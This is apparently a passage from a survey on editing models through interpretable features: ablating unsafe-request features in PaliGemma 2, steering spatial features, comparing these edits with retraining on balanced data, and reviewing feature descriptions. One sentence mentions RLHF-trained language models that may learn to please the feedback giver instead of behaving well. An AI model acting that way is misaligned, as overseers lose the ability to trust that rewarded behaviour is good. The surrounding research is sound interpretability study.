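Like SHIFT, the method relies on people interpreting directions correctly. If someone misreads a direction and leaves it in, the model can still learn the unwanted behaviour through it. Removing a direction that the task needs may make the model learn the task badly, but this mistake is easier to notice because it lowers ordinary performance.

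### Side effects in a model that reads images

Batra and colleagues used the same subtraction to remove features from a model that was already trained. For each of the 1,061 features related to unsafe requests in PaliGemma 2, they subtracted that feature's direction alone, at every layer and wherever the model was processing text. They then measured how often the model complied with requests whose harmful meaning depended on the image.

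For each of six kinds of harm, removing the most effective feature lowered this rate by 18 to 28 percentage points. Across all 1,061 features, the average drop was 9.7 points, and accuracy on ordinary questions about images hardly changed.

Removing some of the features made the model's output collapse instead of making the model refuse. Collapsed output can count as a success if the only measure is how often the model complies with harmful requests. Batra and colleagues say they currently need a separate filter to exclude these features. Anyone repeating such an edit should read samples of the output, including answers to harmless requests.

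Researchers can also strengthen a behaviour, which they do by steering. Batra and colleagues tried this on ten features for spatial relations such as "behind" and "left of". They started with a standard method that needs no descriptions. It averages the model's activations on each of two contrasting sets of examples and adds the difference to the model's representation at one layer. This raised accuracy on spatial questions by 9.0 points on average. Adding differences at several layers increased the gain to 10.8 points, and also adding the direction of the relevant feature increased it to 12.6. Most of the gain therefore came from the contrasting examples, and the feature added a little under 2 points. For one of the ten features, steering slightly reduced accuracy with either method.

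Some features have almost no effect on their own. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports suppressing eight features of an aircraft classifier, one at a time. Suppressing a feature at its most active position barely changed the output, and suppressing it everywhere never changed the predicted class. The features marked parts of the image that mattered to the classifier, but the evidence for each class was spread over many features and positions.

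### Editing without descriptions

Several methods fix the same kinds of fault without using descriptions. The simplest is to collect balanced data and retrain the last layer. In both the dog and biography experiments, the best classifier fitted to balanced data did better than the edits that relied on human or agent judgement. The advantage was sometimes small, as in the biography test, where training on balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 89.0% for SHIFT with further training.

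When an editor has labels for the spurious feature, gradients or measured effects can identify the units responsible, as in Yeo and colleagues' work on CLIP's attention heads. But in the biography test, choosing the 55 features with the largest effects on gender gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing features by hand, perhaps because that ranking doesn't account for how much each feature contributes to recognising professions.

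*Certified Circuits* (2026) selects neurons without using descriptions or labels for the spurious feature. It repeats the search for the neurons behind a class on altered versions of the dataset and keeps the neurons that are selected consistently. A neuron that responds to a spurious feature may drop out when a few images change. On two collections of unusual or difficult images, the resulting circuits reached accuracies of 93% and 94%, while the full model reached 20% and 7%. The circuits' accuracies may be inflated, because a circuit built for one class could score well on that class by predicting it too readily. The method would also keep a spurious feature that is present in every version of the dataset. In the biographies, for example, every nurse is a woman in any sample, so selecting for consistency would not remove the gender features.

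### When a description is worth having

Descriptions help most when no available data can distinguish a model that relies on the wrong feature from one that relies on the right one. Marks and colleagues point out that examples of different classes sometimes come from different sources. If all the X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and all those of healthy patients from another, a classifier can learn to recognise the hospital, and there may be no images that reveal the mistake. They also consider language models trained on human feedback, where pleasing the person giving feedback and behaving well might earn the same reward on every training example. Retraining on the available data can't fix the model in such cases, but someone who reads the feature descriptions can still see that one feature responds to a hospital's markings.

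By this standard, the text experiment does little to show that descriptions are useful. Hernandez and colleagues could search for "text" only because they already knew the fault, and anyone who knows it can retrain the classifier on photographs with random words written on them. Judging whether each unit is relevant to the task, as in MAIA and SHIFT, is more useful because the editor does not have to name the fault first. It also takes more work, since a person or a model must judge every unit on the list.

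A list of 55 described features lets the person approving an edit reject particular removals. A hospital, for example, might accept removing a feature for scanner markings but not one for the patient's age, which could be medically relevant. Retraining doesn't allow this kind of review, because nobody can tell from the new weights what the classifier has stopped using.

The reviewer relies on descriptions when approving removals, though, and a description can leave out some of what a unit responds to. If a feature described as "scanner markings" also responds to a rare fracture, the reviewer may approve a removal they would have refused had they known. The reviewer should see the exemplars and the measured effect of each removal along with the description, as the judges in SHIFT did.
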